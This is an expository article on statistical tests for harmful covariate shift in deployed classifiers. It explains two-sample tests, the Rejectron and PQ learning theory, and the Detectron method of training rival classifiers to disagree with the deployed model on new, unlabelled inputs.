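# Detecting harmful covariate shift by training classifiers to disagree

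## Covariate shift, harm, and tests that need no labels

Learned disagreement tests are statistical tests that operators run on new, unlabelled inputs to judge whether a classifier already in use may have lost accuracy since training. The typical case is medical. For example, a model trained to recognise tumour tissue on microscope slides from three hospitals goes into service at a fourth. The slides arrive on the first day, but the confirmed diagnoses that would show how often the model errs arrive weeks later, or nobody records them in a usable form. Until then, the hospital has only the slides, and the model returns an answer for every one, whether or not it is right.

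Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, measured the loss in a case of this kind. They used Camelyon17, a collection of image patches from lymph-node sections, each labelled by whether its centre contains metastatic tissue. They trained a ResNet-18, a standard image-recognition network, on patches from three hospitals and tested it on patches from another, whose equipment produces visibly higher contrast. Accuracy fell from 93% to 81%, which they could calculate because they had the labels. They proposed a test called the Detectron for situations without labels. It is unrelated to the object-detection software of the same name. The other main system of this kind, D3M, followed in 2025.

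The deployed model is *f*, its training inputs follow the distribution *P*, and the inputs it meets in deployment follow *Q*. Covariate shift means that *P* and *Q* differ while the relation between inputs (covariates) and correct labels stays fixed, so $p(x)$ changes and $p(y \mid x)$ does not. For example, a patch that shows metastasis at one hospital would show it at any other, but the mix and appearance of patches change. The restriction matters because unlabelled inputs alone cannot reveal a change in $p(y \mid x)$. A shift is harmful if it raises the error of *f*, and harmless otherwise.

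The visible difference between new inputs and the training data is a poor guide to harm. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) trained a classifier on photographs of 100 objects taken from angles between 0° and 175°, then gave it the same objects from 180° to 355°. The classifier did as well as before, although the two sets had no viewing angle in common. By contrast, CIFAR-10.1, a set of about 2,000 small photographs that researchers collected as a fresh test set for the popular image-classification benchmark CIFAR-10, looks much like the original. The ResNet-18 that Ginsberg and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 scored 87% on unseen images from the original set and 77% on CIFAR-10.1.

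In a less clear-cut medical example from the same paper, nine routine variables, such as age and resting blood pressure, have visually similar distributions in heart patients from Cleveland and Hungary and in those from Switzerland and Long Beach. A small neural network trained on the first group ranked a random sick patient above a random healthy one 85% of the time in that group, but only 42% of the time in the second, which is worse than chance. A figure that low may also mean that the relation between the variables and the diagnosis changed. Someone who checked the nine histograms one by one would probably have approved the model for use on the second group.

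### Null hypothesis, significance level and power

A statistical test begins with a null hypothesis, a default claim that the data may contradict. In shift detection, the null hypothesis is that *P* and *Q* are the same distribution. The analyst computes a number from the data, called the test statistic, and then finds the p-value, the probability of getting a value at least that extreme if the null hypothesis were true. If the p-value falls below a limit fixed in advance, called the significance level, the analyst rejects the null hypothesis, which in monitoring means raising an alarm.

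Suppose that *f* gives an unsure answer, with no class above 70% probability, on 10% of slides from the training hospitals, and that the new hospital has sent 20 slides. Without any shift, a batch of 20 would contain two unsure answers on average, four or more 13% of the time, and five or more 4.3% of the time. An analyst who tolerates false alarms in at most 5% of unshifted batches therefore sets the alarm threshold at five. A batch with six unsure answers has a p-value of 1.1% and triggers the alarm.

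Power is the probability of an alarm when there is a real shift. With batches of 20 slides, the alarm goes off at five or more unsure answers. If the true share of unsure answers at the new hospital is 30%, this happens in 76% of batches, so the power is 76%. If the true share is only 15%, the power is 17%. With 50 slides, the alarm threshold has to be ten unsure answers to keep false alarms under 5%. Power then rises to 96% against the larger shift but only to 21% against the smaller one.

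The analyst can fix the false-alarm rate in advance. The test's power depends on the number of inputs, how well the chosen statistic picks up the difference, and the size of the shift, which nobody at the new hospital knows. A test that raises no alarm on 20 slides is therefore weak evidence that there is no problem.

### How the ordinary tests work

A two-sample test checks whether two sets of data come from the same distribution. Such tests are old and well understood for one-dimensional data. Images and patient records have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and the four methods below differ mainly in how they reduce such data to a form suitable for testing.

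Black box shift detection makes the reduction with *f* itself. The last layer of a classifier, the softmax, outputs one probability per class. The method compares these probabilities for the new inputs with those for held-out inputs from *P*, one class at a time, using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Its statistic is the largest gap between two cumulative curves,

$$Z = \sup_z |F_P(z) - F_Q(z)|.$$

If 60% of the old slides and 35% of the new ones receive a tumour probability below 0.2, the gap at that threshold is 25 percentage points, and *Z* is the widest such gap at any threshold. Ten classes require ten tests, each of which could raise a false alarm. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level, here 5%, by the number of tests, so the method reports a shift only if at least one of the ten p-values is below 0.5%. Of the methods that Rabanser and colleagues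 compared on simulated image shifts, this one did best overall. But it compares only the distributions of the model's outputs, and many different inputs lead to the same output, so it can miss a shift that leaves the output distribution unchanged. For example, *f* could be confidently wrong about unfamiliar slides yet give each output as often as before. Conversely, if a hospital treats more cancer patients, the outputs will shift even if the model is just as accurate there.

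The classifier two-sample test involves a new classifier with a different task, which is to tell the two data sets apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, describe five steps. Label every old input 0 and every new input 1; shuffle them and set a portion aside; train a binary classifier on the rest; measure its accuracy on the portion set aside; and compare that accuracy with guessing. If *P* and *Q* are equal, the task is impossible, and the number of correct answers among $n$ held-out inputs follows the same distribution as the number of heads in $n$ coin tosses. For a classifier whose true accuracy is $\tfrac12 + \epsilon$, they approximate the power at significance level $\alpha$ as

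$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\epsilon\sqrt{n} - \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha)/2}{\sqrt{1/4 - \epsilon^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. At 70% accuracy and a 5% level this gives over 99% with 100 held-out inputs and about 65% with 25. The formula also shows the weakness of the method, since every input kept for measurement is one fewer for training. Take ten new slides and ten old ones, and hold out half. The classifier has ten examples to learn from, and must then get at least nine of the other ten right. The test compares the inputs themselves, through whatever feature separates them best. Scanner contrast will do, whether or not *f* depends on contrast.

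Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, rests on a kernel, a function $k$ that assigns a similarity to each pair of inputs. Its square is the average similarity within the old data, plus the average within the new, minus twice the average across the two:

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\left[k(X,X') + k(Y,Y') - 2k(X,Y)\right],$$

with $X, X'$ drawn from *P* and $Y, Y'$ from *Q*. If the average similarity is 0.8 within each set and 0.5 across them, the result is 0.6. If the two distributions are equal, it is zero, and for a broad family of kernels it is zero only then. Much depends on the kernel. A simple one judges closeness by the same yardstick everywhere, which serves badly for images. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, therefore put a neural network inside the kernel and train it on part of the data to maximise the ratio of the estimated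 $\mathrm{MMD}^2$ to its standard deviation, a quantity that governs power in large samples. On the remaining data they run a permutation test. They pool the old and new inputs, reassign them at random to two groups many times, and recompute the statistic each time. The share of shuffles that yield a value at least as large as the real one is the p-value. Like the classifier test, deep-kernel MMD compares whole inputs through learned features.

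H-divergence, as defined in *Comparing Distributions by Measuring Differences that Affect Decision Making* (Zhao, Sinha and colleagues, 2022), counts two distributions as different if the lowest achievable loss from a decision is higher on their mixture than on each of them alone. Suppose the decision is to guess one number for a whole data set, and the loss is the squared error. If every old value is 0 and every new value is 1, the best guess for either set has zero loss, while the best guess for the mixture, 0.5, has a loss of 0.25. For images, Ginsberg and colleagues ran the method with variational autoencoders, networks that compress an input and reconstruct it. They fitted one to the old data, one to the new and one to the mixture, subtracted the smaller of the two separate losses from the loss on the mixture, and compared the result with 100 runs without shift. The user chooses the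 loss, and so in principle which differences count, but only some losses register every difference, according to the review *Methods for Quantifying Dataset Similarity* (2023). With the squared-error guess, two distributions with equal mean and variance but different shapes have the same lowest loss as their mixture, so the method misses the difference.

### What a rejection establishes

All four procedures are closely related and test the same null hypothesis, that *P* equals *Q*. Liu and colleagues prove that the distance of a domain classifier's accuracy from one half is an MMD with a particular crude kernel. None of the four statistics depends on whether *f* answers correctly. Black box shift detection does use the answers of *f*, but it records only how often each probability occurs. An H-divergence whose loss measured the errors of *f* directly would come closer to measuring harm, but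 it would need labels for the new inputs, which the hospital lacks. Rejecting the null hypothesis therefore shows that the distributions differ, but not whether *f* has become less accurate.

MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits, shows how small that difference can be. Its training and test sets are supposed to be a random split of one source, but Rabanser and colleagues found a significant shift between them and traced much of it to the digit 6. The sixes lean slightly to the right in the training set and are more open and better centred in the test set. A direct comparison of the two groups of sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, far below the corrected threshold of 6.3 × 10⁻⁵. Their check found the difference harmless, and thousands of researchers had used the split without trouble. With enough data, a good two-sample test will reject for any difference, however trivial,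 so a hospital that tests many slides would see more alarms than one that tests few, even if the slides changed in the same way.

Tests can also miss harmful shifts. The team that assembled CIFAR-10.1 compared it with CIFAR-10 using what amounted to a classifier two-sample test. The test could not reject the null hypothesis that the two sets came from the same distribution, even though many models were less accurate on the new images. Liu and colleagues' deep-kernel test later rejected that hypothesis in about three out of four runs, using about 2,000 images from each set.

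Operators who can get a few labels can check for harm more directly. Rabanser and colleagues suggest having an expert label the new inputs that the domain classifier most confidently identifies as new, then checking *f* on those. In their experiments, this required labels for between 0.1% and 1% of the inputs in the sample. The selected inputs are the most unusual ones, so the estimate is likely to be pessimistic, but this seems sensible where an expert can label a few dozen slides. Learned disagreement tests are for operators who have no labels, or who need a reason to pay for them.

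### Why disagreement is informative

A two-sample test does not take into account what *f* has learned, so it is sensitive to differences that *f* can handle. A model often generalizes beyond the inputs it was trained on. Ginsberg and colleagues trained a small network on MNIST digits rotated by 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80 degrees and tested it every 5 degrees from −25 to 125. Accuracy was nearly the same at all angles between −5 and 85. A domain classifier could learn to distinguish digits rotated by 30 degrees from the training digits, but its alarm would not help someone who only wants the digits read correctly.

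Two classifiers can do equally well on slides from the three training hospitals even if one relies mainly on the shape of the cell nuclei and the other on the colour of the stain, because the two signs always occur together in those hospitals. At a hospital with a different stain, the signs no longer occur together, and the classifiers can give opposite answers for the same slide. One of them must then be wrong, but nothing in the training slides shows which.

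A learned disagreement test deliberately searches for such a rival. Starting from *f*, it trains a further classifier *g* to match *f* on the training data and to differ from it on the new inputs. This should be hard for digits rotated by 30 degrees, because whatever makes *g* accurate at 20 and 40 degrees also pushes it towards the usual answer at 30. It may be easy for slides with an unfamiliar stain. A large network trained for long enough can memorise a different answer for almost any small set of inputs, so the operator has to compare the disagreement on the new inputs with the disagreement that the same training produces on unseen inputs from *P*. In his master's thesis, *Identifying and Characterizing High Dimensional Covariate Shift with Learning Models*, Ginsberg (2023) made that comparison with 100 images each from CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-10.1. After a few training batches, disagreement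 was already much higher on CIFAR-10.1.

Ginsberg and colleagues build this idea into their formal definition, which calls a covariate shift harmful if some group of models, all accurate on *P*, is more likely to disagree on an input from *Q* than on one from *P*. This condition is weaker than a rise in the error of *f*, because *f* may happen to be the model in the group that is right. But if classifiers that are equally good on the training data can easily be made to disagree on the new inputs, then the training data do not determine the correct answers there, and *f*'s accuracy on the old data is no longer a reason to trust it on the new.

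## The Rejectron algorithm and learning with the option to abstain

The idea of training a second classifier to disagree with *f* comes from learning theory. In *Beyond Perturbations*, Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020) set out to build a classifier that can abstain and that makes few mistakes on inputs from any *Q*. Their algorithm, Rejectron, decides where to abstain by looking for classifiers that disagree with *f*. Ginsberg and colleagues based the Detectron on Rejectron.

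A selective classifier consists of an ordinary classifier *f* and a set *S* of inputs that it classifies. It abstains on all other inputs, which in a hospital would be slides for a pathologist to read. No learner (the training procedure as a whole) can handle an arbitrary *Q* without this option. If the training data contain only one kind of slide, they hold no information about any other kind, and a classifier that cannot abstain can be wrong on every slide of another kind. The learner also needs unlabelled inputs from *Q* before it fixes *S*. Any imperfect classifier errs on some input, and *Q* might consist of thousands of near-copies of that input. Each copy looks normal by itself, so the problem is detectable only when many copies are seen together.

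### What PQ learning requires

Goldwasser and colleagues named the task PQ learning. The learner receives *n* labelled inputs from *P* and *n* unlabelled inputs from *Q*, and returns *f* and *S*. Let $\mathrm{rej}_P$ be the probability that the result abstains on a fresh input from *P*, and $\mathrm{err}_Q$ the probability that it answers a fresh input from *Q* and gets it wrong. Given enough data, the learner must achieve

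$$\Pr\left[\mathrm{rej}_P + \mathrm{err}_Q \le \epsilon\right] \ge 1 - \delta$$

for every pair of distributions and any small ε and δ. Either term alone is easy to bring to zero, by answering everything or by answering nothing.

It may seem odd to count abstentions on *P*, since users care about the new inputs. But nobody can promise few abstentions on *Q*, which may have nothing in common with the training data. What does follow is

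$$\mathrm{rej}_Q \le \mathrm{rej}_P + \|P - Q\|_{TV},$$

where the last term, the total variation distance, runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions without any overlap. If the classifier abstains on 2% of old slides and the distance is 0.3, it abstains on at most 32% of the new ones.

Rejectron meets the requirement under strong assumptions. There are only two classes, and the labels contain no mistakes. The true rule $f^*$ is the same under *P* and *Q* and belongs to the function class *F* from which the learner chooses. *F* has limited flexibility, measured by its VC dimension *d*, the largest number of inputs that classifiers in *F* can label in every possible way. The learner also has a perfect empirical risk minimiser, a procedure that finds the classifier in *F* with the fewest errors on any labelled data set.

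### Rejectron round by round

The algorithm first uses the minimiser to train *f* on the labelled inputs. Because $f^*$ is in *F* and the labels are correct, *f* makes no training errors. Each round *t* then has three steps.

1. Form the agreement set $S_t$, which contains the inputs on which *f* and all rivals found so far, $g_1, \dots, g_{t-1}$, give the same answer. In the first round it contains every input.
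2. Find the classifier $g_t$ in *F* with the highest score

$$s_t(g) = \frac{\#\{\text{new inputs in } S_t : g \ne f\}}{n} - \Lambda\,\frac{\#\{\text{training inputs} : g \ne f\}}{n}.$$

3. If the highest score is at most ε, stop, and answer only the inputs in $S_t$. Otherwise keep $g_t$ as a rival and start the next round.

The penalty Λ is *n* + 1 by default. A single disagreement on a training input therefore outweighs disagreement on all the new inputs, so every rival the algorithm keeps agrees with *f* on all the training data.

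Suppose that each slide has one score between 0 and 100, and that *F* consists of rules of the form "tumour if the score is at least θ". There are 20 training slides. The healthy ones all score below 40, the tumours all score 60 or more, and *f* has its threshold at 50. Of 20 new slides, six score between 50 and 60, four score between 40 and 50, and the other ten fall in the ranges that the training slides cover. Set ε to 5%. In the first round, the best alternative rule has its threshold at 60. It agrees with *f* on every training slide and disagrees on six of the 20 new ones, which gives it a score of 0.3. In the second round, a rule with its threshold at 40 disagrees with *f* on the four slides between 40 and 50, for a score of 0.2. In the third round, no rule that fits the training slides disagrees with *f* anywhere in the agreement set, so the algorithm stops. The classifier abstains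 between 40 and 60, because rules that fit the training slides can disagree there.

Suppose instead that all the new slides score between 90 and 95, a range with no training slides. A domain classifier that can pick out this range would identify them as new, but Rejectron would classify them all without abstaining, because every threshold that fits the training data labels them as tumours.

The stopping rule works because $f^*$ is always among the candidates. Since $f^*$ agrees with *f* on every training input, its score equals the share of new inputs that *f* would answer wrongly. While that share exceeds ε, at least one candidate scores above ε and the search continues, even though the algorithm never identifies $f^*$. Each rival that the algorithm keeps removes more than a share ε of the new inputs from the agreement set, so there are at most 1/ε rounds, or 20 if ε is 5%. No training input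 leaves the set, and because *F* is limited, few other inputs from *P* leave it. The share of new inputs outside the final set is the disagreement rate, which the Detectron later uses as a test statistic.

### How much data the guarantee needs

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, Rejectron achieves $\mathrm{err}_Q \le 2\epsilon^*$ and $\mathrm{rej}_P \le \epsilon^*$, where

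$$\epsilon^* = \sqrt{\frac{8d\ln 2n}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/\delta)}{n}.$$

A linear rule on nine variables, such as those of the heart patients, has a VC dimension of 10. With δ at 5% and 1,000 patients in each sample, ε* is 83%, which is too high to be useful. With 100,000 patients in each, it is 9.9%, so the classifier abstains on at most 9.9% of old patients and errs on at most 19.9% of new ones. These are worst-case bounds, and results may be much better in practice. But for some function classes, no learner can bring the sum of the abstention and error rates below the order of $\sqrt{d/n}$, even with unlimited unlabelled inputs. Without shift, ordinary learning achieves an error of order $d/n$, so halving the bound takes about twice the data, rather than the four times needed with shift.

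Label noise weakens the guarantees. Suppose the best rule in *F* errs on 2% of inputs under both distributions, and the learner knows this figure. For some function classes, no learner can then guarantee that its error rate on new inputs and its abstention rate on old ones sum to less than 5%. Rejectron's bound, with a smaller Λ, is much weaker and allows errors on 44% of new inputs and abstentions on 80% of old ones, even with unlimited data. If the labels are wrong at random, with a probability bounded below one half for every input, the learner can correct them first, but this requires an additional sample whose size grows with $n^2$.

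The same paper describes URejectron, a variant for unlabelled training data. It looks for two classifiers that agree on the old inputs and disagree on the new ones. It works for any number of classes but may abstain unnecessarily. In the example with slides between 90 and 95, it would abstain on all of them, because without labels a threshold below the range and one above it look equally good.

Goldwasser and colleagues tested a one-round version of URejectron, which trains a domain classifier to distinguish test inputs from training inputs and rejects those it most confidently identifies as test inputs. The training data were handwritten examples of eight lower-case letters. One test set contained capitals, and another contained one misclassified example of each letter, repeated 3,000 times with tiny changes to a single pixel. The method rejected mostly the capitals or the repeated letters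 and made few errors on the inputs it accepted. SelectiveNet, a leading selective classifier that learns what to reject from training data alone, handled the capitals but failed on the repeated letters. The results support using unlabelled new inputs, but the experiments did not test the search for rivals to *f*, which the paper supports only with proofs.

### One round as one learning problem

The score in step 2 balances two data sets, but the minimiser accepts only one, so Goldwasser and colleagues merge them. They include each training input *n* times with the label that *f* gives it, and each new input in $S_t$ once with the opposite label. On the merged set, a classifier makes *n* errors for every training input on which it contradicts *f*, and one error for every new input on which it agrees with *f*. The classifier with the fewest errors therefore has the highest score for Λ = *n*.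 A classifier that contradicts *f* on even one training input does no better than *f* itself, so the algorithm would never keep it.

For the 20 slides above, the first artificial set has 20 × 20 + 20 = 420 entries. The rival with its threshold at 60 makes 14 errors on it, one for each new slide on which it still agrees with *f*. In general, the first round's set has $n^2 + n$ entries, which is 1,001,000 for *n* = 1,000. The default of *n* + 1 copies raises this to 1,002,000. With 100,000 inputs in each sample, the size at which the bound for the nine-variable rule becomes informative, the set has about ten billion entries.

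### How hard the search is

The minimiser may be impractical to compute, even for small data sets. The artificial set can contain an old slide and a nearly identical new one with opposite labels, and finding the best classifier for such data is much harder than fitting clean labels. The problem is already NP-hard for very simple function classes, so nobody expects a fast algorithm that always succeeds.

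In *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, Kalai and Kanade (2021) showed that PQ learning is possible with weaker requirements. Their algorithm, Slice-and-Dice, splits the inputs by *f*'s prediction. Among the slides that *f* calls healthy, it trains classifiers to pick out new slides while almost never picking out an old one, and it abstains on whatever they pick out. It then does the same for the slides that *f* calls tumours. The split is essential. Suppose that *F* contains only straight boundaries through the origin, that the old inputs are two opposite points *u* and −*u*, and that the new data add another opposite pair, *v* and −*v*. No such boundary separates the old pair from the new pair, but after the split a boundary only has to separate one old point from one new point.

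This needs only a reliable learner, which avoids one type of mistake almost completely and does as well as it can on the other. Kalai and Kanade prove that a function class has an efficient PQ learner exactly when it has an efficient reliable learner. PQ learning appears easier than learning from arbitrarily noisy labels but harder than ordinary learning without shift. For example, rules such as "tumour if features 3, 7 and 12 are all present" are easy to learn from clean data, but a fast PQ learner for them would also yield a fast learner for any moderate number of such rules joined by "or". Theorists have sought a learner of this second kind since 1984.

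A monitor may need only one decision for the whole batch. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) defines such a task, usually abbreviated to TDS learning. The learner either accepts the new data and returns a classifier with error at most ε on them, or rejects the data, and it must accept if *P* equals *Q*. Acceptance certifies accuracy, a guarantee that an ordinary hypothesis test does not give when it raises no alarm. Rejection does not show that a shift is harmful, because the definition also permits the learner to reject harmless shifts. The paper gives efficient algorithms for linear rules and some other classes. These need no perfect minimiser and work for any *Q*, but the training inputs must follow a well-behaved distribution, such as a Gaussian.

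Klivans, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift*, proved that this restriction on *P* is necessary. Suppose a TDS learner accepts batches of *m* old inputs but often rejects batches of *m* new ones. If the old inputs in a batch are replaced with new ones, one at a time, at least one replacement must lower the chance of acceptance by at least the order of 1/*m*. The learner can therefore be used to distinguish a single new input from an old one slightly better than chance, and combining many of these weak distinguishers gives an algorithm that decides for each input whether to abstain. So if *P* can be any distribution, TDS learning is essentially as hard as PQ learning, and under standard conjectures there is no efficient method even for linear rules with a clear gap between the classes. If the learner can request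 labels for inputs of its choice before it sees the new data, however, the same paper gives an efficient PQ learner for linear rules that assumes nothing about *P* or *Q*.

Other successors keep the restriction on *P*. *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* (2024) gives the first efficient PQ learners for several classes under Gaussian training data. *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) covers a wider family of training distributions, for classes that simple polynomials approximate closely from above and below. It also covers "tolerant" TDS learning, in which the learner must also accept small shifts. *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift* (2026) proposes a formulation for noisy labels that is at least as hard as ordinary learning from arbitrarily noisy labels. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) extends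 Rejectron from single inputs to sequences of actions, so that a system trained to imitate an expert can stop when its environment changes.

The efficient algorithms in this line of work cover simple classes such as linear rules, and a ResNet-18 is far more complex. Monitoring such a network requires replacing the perfect minimiser with ordinary training, which may miss the best rival, so a failed search is only weak evidence that no rival exists.

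### Obstacles to practical use

Ginsberg and colleagues had further problems adapting Rejectron to real models. Contradicting *f* means flipping its label when there are two classes, but with ten classes, nine labels contradict *f*, and Rejectron has no rule for choosing among them. Rejectron's copies of the training examples are also impractical when the training set is large, so they replaced the copies with a small weight on the new inputs in the training loss.

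They consider overfitting the most serious problem. Rejectron never checks whether a rival still does well on unseen inputs from *P*. The theorem holds without this check when *d* is small compared with *n*, but a large neural network can have a VC dimension far greater than the number of training examples, which puts ε* above 1. In their experiments, training rivals for many epochs to disagree on a small set from *P* made them less accurate on other inputs from *P*. A network that large can memorise contrary answers for a small batch, so Rejectron could abstain on nearly all the new slides even if they came from the same three hospitals.

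## Training a classifier to disagree with the deployed model

Ginsberg and colleagues keep Rejectron's search for rivals to *f* but replace its perfect minimiser with a short run of ordinary training. They call the resulting rival *g* a constrained disagreement classifier and define it by three properties:

1. It belongs to the same function class as *f* and learns from the training data with the same algorithm.
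2. It performs about as well as *f* on unseen inputs from *P*.
3. It disagrees with *f* on as many of the new inputs as it can without violating the other two conditions.

The function class determines which alternatives to *f* are considered. Ginsberg illustrates this with a toy problem in which a quadratic curve separates two classes, and two sets of new points lie at different distances from the training data. If *g* must be a straight line, it cannot disagree on either set. A quadratic *g* can disagree only on the distant set, while a cubic or more flexible *g* can disagree on both. A *g* from a richer class than *f* could therefore make a shift look dangerous even if *f* handles it well.

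The condition on unseen inputs excludes classifiers that fit the training data but predict arbitrarily on all other inputs. The classifier is trained to disagree as much as possible, but the disagreement it reaches may be well below the maximum.

### How one training run works

For a neural network, *g* starts as a copy of *f*. The procedure records the label that *f* gives to each new input, then mixes training inputs and new inputs in the same batches. On the training inputs, *g* minimises ordinary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that it gives to the correct label. On the new inputs, it minimises the disagreement cross-entropy, which falls as *g* shifts probability away from *f*'s label. Because *g* starts with *f*'s weights, a few passes through the data are usually enough to train it.

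Training *g* uses the same optimiser, learning rate and data augmentation as training *f*. Data augmentation means training a network on randomly altered copies of its inputs. For example, Ginsberg and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 network on images randomly shifted by up to four pixels and mirrored half of the time, which teaches a network to ignore such changes. Without the same augmentation, *g* might lose this ability and disagree with *f* on altered inputs that *f* classifies correctly.

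After each pass through the data, called an epoch, the procedure measures *g*'s accuracy on a validation set of labelled inputs from *P* that *g* does not train on. Training ends when this accuracy falls more than five percentage points below *f*'s (below 82% if *f* scores 87%), or after ten epochs. The published pseudocode checks accuracy only between epochs, so the procedure can return a classifier that is below the limit.

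Ginsberg and colleagues describe two adjustments for very unequal sample sizes. Camelyon17 has 302,436 training patches, so they drew a random 50,000 for each epoch. When there are only a few new inputs, they recommend putting all of them into every batch and filling the rest with random training inputs.

### The disagreement cross-entropy

With two classes, training can simply flip *f*'s label. With *K* classes, it needs a rule for the other *K* − 1 labels. Let $g_c(x)$ be the probability that *g* gives to class *c*, and $f(x)$ the label that *f* chooses. The disagreement cross-entropy is

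$$\tilde{\ell}(x) = -\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{c \neq f(x)} \log g_c(x).$$

This is the cross-entropy between *g*'s output and an even split over all classes except *f*'s. The complete objective for *g* is

$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{|P|+|Q|}\left(\sum_{(x,y) \in P} -\log g_y(x) \; + \; \lambda \sum_{x \in Q} \tilde{\ell}(x)\right),$$

where *P* and *Q* here stand for the two samples, |*P*| and |*Q*| for their sizes, and λ for the weight of a new input relative to a training input. The first sum uses the correct training labels, not *f*'s answers, so if *f* errs on a training input, *g* learns to correct the error.

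Suppose that a slide can be healthy, benign or tumour, and that *f* classifies it as tumour. The loss is lowest, at log 2 or 0.69, when *g* gives tumour no probability and the other two classes 50% each. If tumour is still the most likely class under *g*, it has more than a third of the probability, and the other two share less than two thirds. Even an equal split gives each of them less than a third, so the loss stays above log 3, or 1.10. If the loss is below 1.10, *g* must therefore disagree with *f* on this slide. With *K* classes, the two limits are log(*K* − 1) and log *K*. For ten classes they are 2.20 and 2.30, which are much closer together.

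A loss above the limit does not prove that *g* agrees with *f*. If *g* gives benign 98% and the other two classes 1% each, it disagrees with *f*, but its loss is 2.31. If *g* still favours tumour, with 80%, and gives the other two classes 10% each, its loss is almost the same, 2.30. Ginsberg and colleagues chose a loss that is lowest when *g* spreads its probability evenly over the alternatives because they wanted *g* to be as uncertain as possible on shifted inputs.

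Maximising ordinary cross-entropy for *f*'s label would be simpler, but this means minimising $\log g_{f(x)}(x)$, which has no lower bound. If *f* predicts tumour, the value is −4.6 when *g* gives tumour a probability of 1% and −9.2 at 0.01%, and it keeps falling even though *g* stopped predicting tumour long before. Reductions in loss on a few new inputs can then dominate the total loss, while *g* gets worse on the training data.

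The simpler loss also updates *g* at the wrong time, weakly at the start and most strongly once *g* already disagrees with *f*. A network computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, before converting the scores to probabilities. If *p* is the probability *g* gives to *f*'s label, the slope of the simpler loss with respect to that label's logit is 1 − *p*, while the slope of the disagreement cross-entropy is *p*. At the start, when *g* is still a copy of a confident *f* and *p* is 99%, the slopes are 0.01 and 0.99. Once *p* has fallen to 1%, they are 0.99 and 0.01.

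### The weight of a new input

Ginsberg and colleagues derive the small weight λ, which replaces Rejectron's copies of the training data, from a counting argument. Suppose that *g* earns one point for each training input on which it is right and λ points for each new input on which it disagrees with *f*. A single extra correct answer on the training data should be worth more than disagreement on all the new inputs together, so λ|*Q*| must be less than 1. They therefore set

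$$\lambda = \frac{1}{|Q|+1}.$$

With 20 new slides, the weight is 1/21, so disagreement on all 20 adds up to 20/21, or about 0.95 points. The paper reports that the weight needed no tuning. If all 20 slides appear in every batch, *g* trains on each of them many times per epoch, and the weight has to be smaller. With 100 batches per epoch, it becomes 1/2,100.

This argument is based on the number of right and wrong answers, but training minimises a loss that has no upper limit. Suppose that *f* gives tumour a probability of 99.8% and the other two classes 0.1% each on all 20 slides. The disagreement cross-entropy of each slide then starts at 6.9 and can fall to 0.69. After weighting, this can lower the total loss by up to 5.9. A training slide on which the probability of the correct label drops from 60% to 40% adds only 0.41, so *g* could get 14 such slides wrong and still reduce the total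 loss. The weight strongly favours agreement on the training data but cannot guarantee it, so the accuracy check on unseen inputs is still necessary.

### Decision trees

Many models for tables of patient data consist of decision trees, which split patients into groups by one variable at a time. Some tree-building algorithms cannot minimise an arbitrary loss by gradient descent, so Ginsberg and colleagues encode disagreement in the training data. They copy each new input *K* − 1 times, give each copy a different one of the labels that *f* did not predict, and weight each copy by 1/(*K* − 1).

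For example, each patient in the heart disease data has a grade from 0 (healthy) to 4 (most severe). If *f* predicts grade 2, the new patient appears four times, with labels 0, 1, 3 and 4. With 20 new patients, each patient's weight of 1/21 is split equally among four copies, so each of the 80 copies has a weight of 1/84. For any model that learns by minimising cross-entropy, training on these weighted copies gives exactly the same objective as the formula above. For other models, the objective is only analogous, so the limits log(*K* − 1) and log *K* may not apply. In their experiments, Ginsberg and colleagues merged grades 1 to 4 into one class, so they could flip the label without making copies.

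### Several classifiers in sequence

A single *g* may find only one way to disagree. It might rely on the colour of the stain, for example, and miss slides on which the shape of the nuclei would suggest a different answer. Ginsberg and colleagues therefore train an ensemble of classifiers in sequence. As in Rejectron, each *g* tries to disagree with *f* only on the new inputs where every earlier *g* agreed with it, but the sequence ends after a fixed number of classifiers, five by default, or when no inputs remain. The disagreement rate is the share of new inputs on which at least one *g* differs from *f*.

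Suppose the first classifier disagrees on 8 of 20 slides, the second on 3 of the remaining 12, the third on 1 of the remaining 9, and the next two on none of the remaining 8. The disagreement rate is 12/20, or 60%. The weight on each slide is 1/21 in the first run, 1/13 in the second and 1/10 in the third. Each slide therefore counts for more as the set shrinks, but all the slides in the set together still count for less than one training input.

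Every classifier in the sequence starts again from *f* and has to meet the same accuracy limit. To check whether the classifiers met it, Ginsberg and colleagues used ensembles of ten on CIFAR-10 in 100 runs, each with 50 images to disagree on. Accuracy on unseen CIFAR-10 images did not fall much as the ensemble grew. At every ensemble size, disagreement was higher on the shifted images from CIFAR-10.1 than on unseen CIFAR-10 images.

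### What happens when training goes on too long

A large network can memorise contrary answers, so *g* eventually disagrees with *f* on every image in a small set, whether the images come from *Q* or *P*. The disagreement rate is then 100% in both cases and contains no information about shift.

Ginsberg and colleagues observed this in a longer run comparing CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-10.1. They combined all 100 images from one of the two sets with training images to make a batch of 512, and trained each classifier on only one batch. After every batch, they removed the images on which the classifier disagreed with *f*. They stopped after 150 batches, or earlier if ten in a row produced no new disagreement. The average gap between the disagreement rates on the two data sets was widest at around 50 batches, then shrank because both rates approached 100%.

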